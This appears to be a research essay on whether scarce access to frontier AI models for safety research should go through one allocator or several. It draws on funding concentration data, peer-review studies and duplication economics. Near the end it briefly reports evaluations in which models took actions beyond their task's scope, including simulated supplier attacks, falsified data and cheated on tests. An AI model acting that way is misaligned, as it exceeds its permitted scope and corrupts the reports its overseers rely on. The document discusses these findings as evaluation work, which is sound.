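| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
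| OpenAI Foundation | none | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Seven others | $32m | 6% | $138m | 7% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives a lower figure of $351 million for its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grants in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Using that figure, its 2025 share would be 69%. The shares are approximate because some money passes through two funders and some totals include other causes.

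Economists often measure market concentration by $H$, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. Its reciprocal, $1/H$, is the number of equal-sized firms that would be equally concentrated. By this measure, the table's funders were equivalent to 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and are equivalent to 3.0 in 2026. If the funders' errors have a positive correlation $r$, the effective number is lower, at $1/(H + r(1-H))$. With a correlation of 0.4, which is only a guess, the 13 funders of 2026 would count as 1.7.

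Many different pairs of people make Coefficient's grant decisions, because a typical grant now needs sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. But they work to a common strategy and depend largely on one source of money, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year, out of more than $1 billion for all causes, which suggests that Good Ventures still supplied roughly four-fifths.

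Moskovitz also supports smaller funds. In 2026 he provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round, and Tallinn provided the rest. Both men contributed to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools donors' money and relies on outside evaluators. The two funds can make different choices because their evaluators differ, but a proposal that both donors disliked would have trouble getting money from either fund.

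The largest new donor in 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million, although it had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. Its arrival makes funding less concentrated but also ties more of it to a developer of frontier models, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that most developers use, has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years. The investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years. Astralis comes closer to what the diversification argument needs, since it pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies.

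### Other ways for brokers to converge

Brokers can share reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares evaluated proposals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and now do so for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, another funder in the table, also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. If two panels of three share even one member, and the reviewers otherwise judge independently, the panels' average scores have a correlation of one third.

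Reviewers who never meet may still have read the same papers and seen the same early results, so misleading evidence misleads them all. In the version of the jury theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers most realistic, adding voters improves the majority's judgement only up to a limit set by how often their shared evidence points the right way. If that evidence is misleading 30% of the time, the majority of even a very large group will be right only 70% of the time. The enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders before 2025 was a shared error of roughly this kind.

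Evidence from AI judges suggests that a common background makes their errors more similar, but that different backgrounds are not enough to make them independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a test of 21 judges, some of them built on models from the same family. The errors of judges in the same family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges in different families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

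Brokers can also imitate one another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces the research organisation's funding commitments for 2025 and names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The announcement doesn't show whether all five reached a favourable view separately or some took reassurance from the others. Shared infrastructure could make imitation easier. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of funding opportunities with a "trust and signal layer" on top, which would save funders time but also show each of them what the others thought.

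In the simplest model of imitation, each member of a group copies an opinion leader with some probability. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the condition for a very large group to still become infallible: the probability of copying must stay below $1 - 1/(2p)$, where $p$ is each member's chance of being right when judging alone. For $p = 0.7$, that is about 29%. With more copying, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) converts this sort of influence into correlations. In the simplest case, where everyone is equally competent and followers copy with probability $c$, the correlation between two followers is $c^2$. Copying half the time gives a correlation of only 0.25, and a correlation of 0.6 requires copying about 77% of the time.

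All these brokers would depend on the same developers for access. If a developer must approve each team, as OpenAI does in its pilots, it can refuse any team a broker chooses. Suppose it approves the unconventional project above with probability 0.3, independently of the brokers. The project's 66% chance with three independent brokers then falls to 20%, and adding more brokers could raise that to at most 30%. Brokers might also avoid proposing teams that they expect the developer to refuse, in which case the developer's preferences would affect their choices even if it never refused anyone.

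### How to measure the correlation

The easiest data to collect are lists of awards. *Announcing Trace* introduced Manifund's public database of AI safety grants, which covered over 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders by November 2026 and shows how often two funders supported the same organisation. But lists of awards omit the applicants that every funder rejected, and including them can completely change how independent the funders appear.

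In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the correlation between two panels' choices depends heavily on how many applicants both rejected. The Main and Freedom panels both supported 46 of the 88 listed grants, while Main alone supported 14, Freedom alone 25 and neither of them three. Treating each panel's choice as a yes or a no gives a correlation of −0.15, a slight tendency to support different grants. If both panels had also rejected another 100 applicants, the correlation would be +0.55. The announcement doesn't include the number they rejected.

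Reviewers' names would reveal direct overlap, but three of the fund's 12 evaluators in 2025 chose to remain anonymous. Scores would be more informative than names or awards if reviewers recorded them before talking to one another. The fund's evaluators adjusted their scores during discussion, so the published award amounts may show more agreement than their initial scores did. Lightcone Commons is an unusually good place to compare scores because several groups judge some of the same applicants, including unsuccessful ones, when it imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. The comparison would require little more than permission to see the scores.

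The formula needs the correlation between brokers' errors, but even perfect records would show only how often brokers agree. Kohli could tell the two apart because 100 people had labelled each item. Nobody has such labels for alignment agendas, so brokers who agree because they are right would look as dependent as brokers who share a mistake. One remedy would be to give brokers old proposals whose results are now known, with the names removed, and see whether the brokers make the same mistakes. This would work best for narrow techniques, since no agenda as a whole has yet clearly succeeded or failed.

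### Whether independence costs competence

A sceptic could still object that the best judges resemble each other because they are good. They know the literature and trust sound methods, and an outsider might differ from them mostly by being wrong. The mathematics of voting supports this worry. If an expert is right 80% of the time and two independent newcomers are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 74% of the time. Kohli also found that the best single AI judge did about as well as the panel of nine on one dataset and better on two others.

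But Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking the answers. In alignment research, a funder would have to pick the expert by reputation, which comes largely from the expert's own community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues, in defence of large groups, that any proxy for competence may be misleading.

The voting calculation also exaggerates the cost of weak brokers, because brokers do not vote on each other's awards. A weak broker wastes its own share and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that in the running example the brokers favouring B and C choose teams badly, so that each unit they award achieves only a fraction $q$ of what it should. The chance of success is

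$$0.5\,s(4) + 0.5\,s(4q).$$

This equals 0.475 when $q$ is about 0.38, so the two weak brokers could waste about 60% of their access and the group would still do as well as three able brokers that all back A. If they wasted about 45%, the group would still match the single overconfident broker.

A broker's mistakes about security can harm everybody. A team that leaks a model's weights does damage far beyond its broker's share of access, and the developer might respond by ending access for every broker. Diverse opinions on whether a workspace is secure add little, so the case for independence is much stronger for judgements about which research is worth trying.

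The most practical form of the objection is that there are too few competent evaluators to staff several brokers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on very few advisers. Manifund's estimates imply that Coefficient employs about 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff at the 13 funders. A new access broker would have to hire from this pool, train outsiders or rely on part-time judges.

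Part-time judges can sometimes do well. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2023 four people with their own budgets gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund chose this example while raising money, and the later grant is better evidence that another funder approved than that the research succeeded. One of the four was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, so the group had ties to the field's usual circles.

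## What research funding shows about one allocator and several

Research funders, like access brokers, must choose among proposals before anyone knows which will succeed. Their record is the closest real evidence for premise 3, that a single allocator will not spread access well, and premise 4, that several would do better. Most of the studies are about individual reviewers or panels. A few compare funders with different rules, and hardly any are about the number of funders.

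### How far reviewers agree

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, spends more than 80% of its budget on grants judged by outside scientists. It doesn't let researchers watch its review meetings, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers score and criticise 25 real applications, with two to four reviewers for each. The reviewers did not agree at all, either in their scores or in their written criticisms. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned weaknesses into a score, but that this varied between reviewers. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application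 than on the research.

If that were true of all grant review, applying to a single broker would be close to entering a lottery. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why it probably isn't. The usual measure of agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

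Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between applications and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between reviewers of the same application. NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects in the experiment, some of them only after revision. They were probably all fairly good, which makes $\tau^2$ small however careful the reviewers are. Erosheva and colleagues took 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer. For the average of three reviewers it is

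$$\frac{3 \times 0.34}{1 + 2 \times 0.34} \approx 0.61,$$

which they consider good. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds of the same applications, their estimate fell to zero.

Reviewers can therefore separate weak proposals from good ones but can barely rank the good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the application in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top ones. An access broker would mostly have the harder task of choosing among good applicants, because deep access is so scarce that they will probably outnumber the places.

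Reviewers' agreement also varies between programmes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found it generally very high in a European Union research programme. *Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, averaging between 0.50 and 0.65. Little of the disagreement came from reviewers who habitually differed from their colleagues. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Each application went to only one funder, though, so the data cannot show whether a second funder would have decided differently.

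Noise of this kind has mixed implications for premise 3. If a single broker's reviewers choose almost at random among good proposals, the broker will spread access somewhat by accident, as a lottery would, and its beliefs will have less influence on who gets access than proponents of diversification fear. But a good team can also easily be rejected by chance. A second broker would give it another chance, as would a single broker that let teams reapply to different reviewers.

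### Four panels with the same applications

An earlier paper from the same project comes closer to testing several allocators. For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and divided them into four panels of eight to 12 people. Three panels met at a hotel near Chicago and one met by video. They reviewed a pool of 25 cancer research applications, although not every panel received every application. Most participants who answered a survey said the meetings were very similar or identical to real ones.

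In each panel, three assigned reviewers scored an application before the meeting, and the panel discussed only the better-scoring half of its applications. Fourteen of the 25 applications went to all four panels. Twelve of these were discussed in at least one panel, but only two were discussed in all four. If each panel had tossed a coin for each application, on average about 13 would have been discussed in at least one panel and about one in all four.

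Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

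Video recordings suggest how this happened. Reviewers often justified their scores aloud or challenged one another's. In one meeting, the chair said the reviewers' concerns were serious for an application scored 4, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). All three reviewers changed their scores to 5, while reviewers in another panel gave the same application a 3. Each of the four panels developed its own interpretation of the scores, and nothing aligned those interpretations.

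This is some of the best evidence for premise 4. The panels drew their members from the same pool of successful cancer researchers, yet their final verdicts were practically unrelated. Brokers that deliberated separately might likewise choose different teams, even if their staff had similar backgrounds. But one broker with several panels could get the same variety if each panel made its own awards.

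The comparison between panels covers only the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, all of fairly high quality. The panels also judged proposals one by one. Reviewers can disagree about which laboratory deserves a grant but agree about which theory is worth pursuing, and for alignment agendas the agreement about theories matters more. If four brokers chose four different interpretability teams, they would look independent but would have backed only one agenda.

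### Whether reviewers mark down novel proposals

Noise in brokers' judgments gives an unusual proposal a chance, but a systematic dislike of unusual proposals would count against it with every broker. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested for such a bias in a real competition at a US medical school. The school offered $2,500 for each of the 12 best short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Evaluators and applicants were anonymous to each other, and the evaluators did not confer.

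A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject headings. The researchers then measured novelty as the fraction of possible pairs of those headings that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical publications. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustment for the applicants' publication records, the topics and other features of the proposals. That difference is large, about one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

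The evidence on novelty is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers could assign evaluators at random but not novelty, and their estimate uses only the 689 scores for which they had full information about the applicant. They could not rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down. A broker looking for rare successes might still want to back such proposals, for the reasons that make a portfolio worthwhile, but this evidence would not show that its reviewers were wrong.

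Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which counts against the idea that specialists favour their own agenda. Because the assignment was random, this difference is much better evidence of cause and effect than an observational one would be. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws. If interpretability specialists ran an access broker, they might be unusually hard on interpretability proposals. They could still consider interpretability the field most worth supporting, but the experiment shows that expertise and favouritism need not go together.

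Premise 4 depends partly on whether different judges share the dislike of novelty. The novelty penalty did not vary with an evaluator's distance from the proposal's subject, so recruiting outsiders would probably not remove it. Boudreau and colleagues warn that combining more opinions has limited value when they share a bias. Several brokers with ordinary reviewers could therefore all turn down the same strange idea. But the evaluators all worked at one institution, so the study can't show whether evaluators elsewhere would have had different tastes. A broker that set out to support very novel work might help more than several brokers that used the same sort of peer review.

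### A funder with different rules

Funders can differ in the terms they offer as well as in the research they prefer. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation that supports biomedical research, chooses scientists rather than projects, gives them several years of support and lets them change direction. NIH grants last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop at once if NIH does not renew them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the effects of these differences in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011).

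In an early version of the paper, described by MIT News, the economists studied 73 life scientists who received HHMI support in 1993, 1994 or 1995, following them until 2006. The HHMI scientists were already eminent, so the economists compared them with two similarly accomplished groups who had NIH grants: 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT awards, which support highly promising projects. They counted how many of each scientist's papers were among the most cited 5% or 1% in their fields. They also recorded how often the scientists began to use new keywords, to detect changes in research direction.

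The HHMI scientists published highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison groups, and their work moved into new areas more often. This is good evidence that an allocator's rules can affect which ideas scientists try, but weaker evidence that HHMI's rules caused the whole difference. HHMI picks people it expects to do exceptionally well, and a comparison based on past achievements can't capture everything its selectors noticed. HHMI's money and prestige may also have helped, apart from the long terms.

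The study compares two sets of rules, so it gives little direct evidence about how many allocators a field should have. NIH could offer HHMI's terms itself, and its MERIT awards departed somewhat from its standard grants. A single access broker could likewise offer both short projects and long appointments.

A second allocator may be useful mainly because it allows comparison. HHMI funded scientists on different terms from NIH without needing NIH's approval, so economists could compare what scientists of similar standing did under each. A single access broker could block a different way of awarding access before anyone learned whether it worked.

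### Several agencies or one science department

The United States has long paid for science through many agencies. *Federally Funded Research* (1991), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, called the system a "conglomeration of many separate systems". NIH supports medical research, for example, while the Department of Energy and the armed forces support research for their own purposes. A popular argument is that this has made American science stronger, because a scientist turned down by one agency can apply to another.

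A Senate committee asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, what criteria the government should use to divide its research money. The Academies responded with *Allocating Federal Funds for Science and Technology* (1995). At the time, the government had no standard process for dividing the money, according to the Academies' *Current Processes for Allocating Federal R&D Funds*. Almost every federal department and agency paid for some research. The Academies' committee thought that American research had been extraordinarily successful, and it was unenthusiastic about a single Department of Science. It wanted agencies to keep the research that served their missions.

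According to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *NAS/NAE Report Addresses Federal S&T Budget Planning* (1995), the committee judged that the existing system worked well while missions and funding were growing but was less suitable when budgets were static or falling. It therefore proposed a new process that would give the government an integrated view of science spending across all the agencies, while the agencies kept their own programmes.

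Access to frontier models is more like the tighter budget. Adding a broker would not add engineers or secure desks at the developer, so a bad award by one broker would leave less for the others. An overall view of the awards would also help. In the running example, brokers that did not know one another's awards did worse than a single broker, even when they knew the true odds.

The Academies' report is an experienced committee's judgement, not a measurement. American science had many agencies, but it also had a lot of money and strong universities, and nobody could observe the same country with a single science department. No one appears to have measured how research output changes when the number of funders changes but total funding stays the same, which would be the most direct evidence for premise 4.

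### The dispute over Alzheimer's research

Alzheimer's research is often cited as a field that backed one idea for too long. About three decades ago, many scientists came to believe that the disease begins when a protein called amyloid-beta forms sticky plaques between neurons, setting off events that destroy the brain. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's* (2022) recounts how this "amyloid cascade hypothesis" quickly gained wide support. Decades of work and billions of dollars went into trials of drugs that target the plaques, but almost none showed a meaningful benefit to patients.

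Critics say that the hypothesis also kept other ideas from getting a fair trial. For *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's cabal thwarted progress* (2019), the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists with unorthodox ideas, who said that believers in the hypothesis had thwarted them for decades. An opinion piece in Scientific American similarly says that journals, conferences and professional societies rewarded the accepted view while money flowed away from other plausible theories.

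A former reviewer for the Alzheimer's Association, a charity that funds research, describes on the Good Science Project's website how the association wanted the two reviewers of each application to agree on a score. The former reviewer would give a 9 to an original proposal that did not involve amyloid, and a colleague who believed in amyloid would give it a 1. The association then told them to find a score that both could accept. A score near the middle would make a proposal that one expert thought outstanding look mediocre. If each reviewer had controlled a separate budget, the proposal would have gone ahead.

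In defence of the amyloid camp, Begley herself writes that the "cabal" was neither organised nor nefarious, and that its members sincerely thought concentrating money on amyloid was the surest way to an effective drug. Rare inherited forms of the disease result from mutations that affect the production of amyloid-beta, which is strong evidence that the protein can start the disease. Their case was later helped by a large trial in which Leqembi, an antibody that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by about a quarter over 18 months. Critics regard that as a small benefit, and Science Friday's *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure* calls the results lacklustre, but it is more than many people expected after the trials of the previous decades.

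The defenders can also question the evidence of crowding out. Begley chose to interview scientists whose ideas were outside the dominant view, and most applicants for research money are rejected, including many with poor ideas. The interviews make it credible that reviewers were hostile, but they do not show how much money the alternatives would have received without that hostility, or that any of them would have led to a treatment. Nobody can test what a more even division of the money over the last 30 years would have produced.

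However, the critics' argument can hold even if amyloid was a good bet. In the running example, an allocator that correctly thinks A is the most likely agenda still gives about half of its access to B and C. Begley also argues that even if treatments must attack amyloid, they will probably need additional steps, including some that the field ignored. If so, neglecting the alternatives was a mistake whether or not the hypothesis was right. Concentrating on amyloid would have made sense only if it was overwhelmingly more likely than its rivals, or if only a very large effort could have made progress.

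Alzheimer's research had several funders, although people often cite it as a warning against a single allocator. According to Begley, the money for amyloid came from government, foundations and drug companies. If the critics are right, these funders had separate budgets but similar prior beliefs, perhaps because they relied on the same experts and published results. Science Friday's account adds research misconduct to the causes, and a fraudulent result that everyone trusts misleads every funder at once. The case therefore supports the concern in premise 3 that a dominant belief can narrow a field. It also counts against any version of premise 4 that relies only on the number of allocators, because a dissenting scientist needed a funder with different beliefs.

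### What carries over to model access

The evidence about judges probably transfers best to access brokers. Brokers would ask experts to compare short written proposals for uncertain research, as NIH does, and there is little reason to think alignment experts would rank good proposals more reliably than cancer researchers do. Discussion would probably make each broker's panel agree more without making it more accurate. If reviewers mark down very novel ideas, they may well do so at least as strongly in alignment, where there is no agreement on what a successful result would look like.

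A second chance may also be worth more to an alignment researcher than to a medical researcher. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists abandoned between a third and a half of the projects that funders had rejected. A scientist without a grant can sometimes do a smaller version of the work with money from elsewhere, but a researcher who needs a particular closed model's training records can do nothing useful without them.

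The evidence about funders applies less well to brokers, because money is much easier to divide than access. A funder can halve a grant, and a laboratory can combine small grants from several sources. Deep access has a fixed cost, so half an access award may be worth much less than half as much as a full one. The number of funders in American science is therefore a poor guide to the number of brokers that one developer could support.

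Funders are also more independent than access brokers would be. HHMI can support a scientist without asking NIH, and a federal agency can spend its budget on a project that other agencies dislike. Access brokers would all depend on the developer, so several of them would offer less protection than the same number of funders.

The comparison is also harder because researchers measure success in different ways. The HHMI study counted citations, which show whether other scientists used a paper, but an alignment method could attract many citations and then fail on a more capable model. Even within medicine, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that reviewers' scores are a poor guide to what a grant will produce.

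Almost none of this research experimentally varies the number of allocators. A direct test would give one body a budget for a field, divide an equal budget among several bodies for a comparable field, and follow the results for years. Pier and colleagues had four panels judge the same applications, but the panels had no money to award and nobody examined what their choices would have produced. The evidence for several brokers is therefore firmer on how individual reviewers and panels judge proposals than on what changes when a field has more than one funder.

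## The objection that brokers duplicate effort

Several brokers may support the same work without knowing it. If deep access is scarce, using it twice on one question seems wasteful, and a single broker that sees every award could avoid this. The objection is to premise 5, that the gain from a better spread of access outweighs the drawbacks of having several allocators. How much it matters depends on what counts as duplication and how often it happens.

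### Repeats, replications and double reviews

People use "duplication" for three different things. In an unknowing repeat, two teams run much the same experiment because neither has heard of the other. In a replication, a team deliberately reruns an experiment to check the result. In a double review, two brokers read the same application, which takes up reviewers' time but no extra model access unless both brokers approve it and the team accepts access from both.

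Having several brokers helps no one unless some applications are reviewed twice, because the second review is a rejected team's second chance. Double reviews are common in research funding. *Impact of funding on biomedical research* reports that 38 of 114 investigators had applied to other funders for the same project at the same time, although only ten got money from both their review committee and an outside funder. US rules forbid paying twice for the same work, but under the policy in NIH's *Case Study in Research Integrity*, researchers may send identical applications to separate federal agencies if they disclose the overlap.

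### Why rivals choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that running several research projects in parallel need not be wasteful, because nobody knows which will succeed. But they conclude that rival research units would choose projects that are too similar.

In the model, two units each pick a project from a line. The closer together the projects are, the more their results are correlated, and projects far from the middle of the line cost more. If the results have qualities $x_1$ and $x_2$, society uses only the better one and gains $\max(x_1, x_2)$, minus the costs. The unit with the better result takes the whole reward. When a unit picks a project farther from its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the unit fails. Society benefits from that but the unit doesn't, so it picks a project closer to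 its rival's than is best for society.

This could affect brokers in the running example, where agendas A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right. Suppose each of three brokers backs one agenda, one broker's award is enough to solve the problem if the agenda is right, and brokers that back the same agenda share the credit equally. If one broker backs A and another backs B, the third can expect 0.25 from sharing A but only 0.2 from backing C alone, so it joins A. No broker would then gain by switching. Nobody backs C, so the chance of success is 0.8 instead of 1.

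The loss is much smaller with the diminishing returns assumed earlier, where four units do not exhaust an agenda. If each broker gives all its units to one agenda, the same incentives lead to eight units on A and four on B. This allocation succeeds with probability 0.622, compared with 0.632 for the equal split. Similar choices do little harm because the second broker's teams on A are mostly trying something new.

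Dasgupta and Maskin studied competing researchers, not sponsors, and a broker would face the same incentive only if its funders judged it by the successes it could claim. The result also relies on unusual projects costing more. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that without this assumption, both society and the rivals would want projects as different as possible. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, similarly found that neither society nor firms prefer correlated projects for their own sake. Unusual alignment agendas probably do cost a broker more, because there are fewer trained teams and less software to build on.

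According to *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, firms that try to block rivals from a line of research can make the whole portfolio too diverse. *The road not taken* finds that mergers reduce both duplication and the variety of projects that firms develop. If brokers behaved like the firms in the merger study, merging them would remove some duplicated work but also some agendas that nobody else would back.

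### How much duplication researchers have measured

In 2013, Harold Garner, Lauren McIver and Michael Waitzkin published an analysis in Nature of overlapping grants from five US funders, including NIH, the Department of Defense and a breast cancer charity. They used text-similarity software to compare public summaries of grants going back to 1985, then read the 1,300 most similar pairs. According to The Transmitter's *Money matters*, they judged that 167 pairs overlapped significantly. Those grants came to about $200 million, of which perhaps $69 million paid for the same project twice. All the grants in the collection were worth about $200 billion, so the suspected duplicates were roughly 0.035% of the money.

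Accounts of the study differ on its size. Virginia Tech's *Double-dipping scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding* (2013) gives 858,717 summaries, while Reason's *Researchers Research Research Oversight, Conclude Research Needs More of It* (2013) gives more than 630,000. The uncertainty about how many grants were real duplicates matters more. The researchers did not have the full grant files, and Physics Today's *Duplication of grant funding may have reached $70 million* (2013) notes that only a third of the overlapping grants ran at the same time, so many of the others may have been legitimate renewals. Garner, however, thought the software had missed many cases. If it missed them at the same rate as when checking scientific papers for plagiarism, duplicates could be 2.5% of all funding, or $5.1 billion since 1985.

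Garner and his colleagues were looking for researchers who had been funded twice for one project, so even the 2.5% figure does not measure what critics of having several brokers fear most, which is unrelated teams happening to run the same experiment. A single team would struggle to get deep access twice for one project, because the developer would notice the same people requesting the same records through two brokers.

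Structural biology provides a better measure of unknowing repeats. Researchers deposit each protein structure they work out in a database, which keeps it hidden until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases where two or more teams had deposited the same structure before a rival's became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. One project in each race came first, so only about 2.5% of all projects were repeats. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the database.

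These figures leave out teams that gave up before depositing anything, so the true rate is higher. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of several such studies, still puts independent discovery at only about 2–3% of papers, with a higher rate for ideas that people can already see will be important. This is a reason to expect more repeats in research on frontier models, since every team with access to a new model may want to know whether it lies or recognises tests. These teams also often cannot publish what they learn, so others are less likely to hear of it.

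### Outside tests of the same AI model

Nobody appears to have measured how much outside teams with access to frontier models duplicate each other's work, but several groups have tested the same model. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 on separate subjects, including long autonomous tasks, scheming, cyber attack and the planning of laboratory work.

The testers of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, overlapped more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by both Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in AISI's tests the model sometimes took actions outside the explicit scope of its task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, and that Apollo found it falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both groups tested the model's alignment, but they learned about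 different behaviours.

Two groups also tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computer systems, and their results look quite different. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports a perfect score on simulated network attacks but no successful attack on fully hardened targets. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a later test on a simulated corporate network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The two findings may not conflict, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra starting access. Even so, people clearly learned something from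 a second test of roughly the same ability that they could not have learned from the first.

In most of these cases, the developer knew what each group was doing. OpenAI also gave the assessors in its 2026 pilots different assignments. A critic can reasonably say that the tests complement one another because one allocator coordinated them. Several brokers might coordinate less well, but the developer would still know about every team and could point out a duplicate test before it began.

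### How much waste the argument can bear

In the running example, three overconfident brokers that each back a different agenda succeed with probability 0.632. Suppose a fraction $w$ of each broker's four units goes on repeats that cannot produce anything new. Each agenda then gets $4(1-w)$ useful units, and the chance of success is

$$s(4(1-w)) = 1 - e^{-(1-w)}.$$

If a quarter of the access is wasted, this is 0.528, about the same as a single overconfident broker's 0.529. The table gives the break-even share of wasted access for each kind of single broker. It assumes that the single broker wastes nothing, which favours the single broker, because its own teams can also repeat each other's work.

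| Single broker | Its chance of success | Waste at which three differing brokers only match it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true odds | 0.657 | None, since they are already behind |
| Believes 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.626 | Under 2% |
| Believes 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.529 | 25% |
| Puts everything on A | 0.475 | 36% |

Three brokers would lose their advantage over a single, moderately overconfident broker even if work were repeated only as often as it is in structural biology. If the single broker were badly overconfident, repeats would have to be about ten times as common to cancel the advantage.

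The objection is also weakest in the case calculated here, because brokers that back three different agendas would rarely run the same experiment, apart from shared groundwork such as building test environments. Duplication is most likely when all the brokers favour A, but that group succeeds with a probability of only 0.475 even if no effort is wasted, and 0.447 if a quarter is. Most of the harm in that case comes from the brokers' similar beliefs, and ending the duplication would raise the probability of success by only 0.028.

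### When a repeat is worth paying for

Dasgupta and Maskin explicitly exempt independent confirmation from their claim that a second discovery adds nothing. Suppose one in five new methods for detecting deception works, and that 80% of the methods that work pass a test, as do 20% of those that don't. A method that passes once has a 50% chance of working. If it passes a second test with independent errors, that chance rises to 80%. An allocator about to commit a lot of access to the method would probably want the second test.

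Some results on frontier models are fragile enough to need an independent check. When METR (2026) measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, though the higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. A second group with its own method of detecting cheating could show whether the lower figure was sound.

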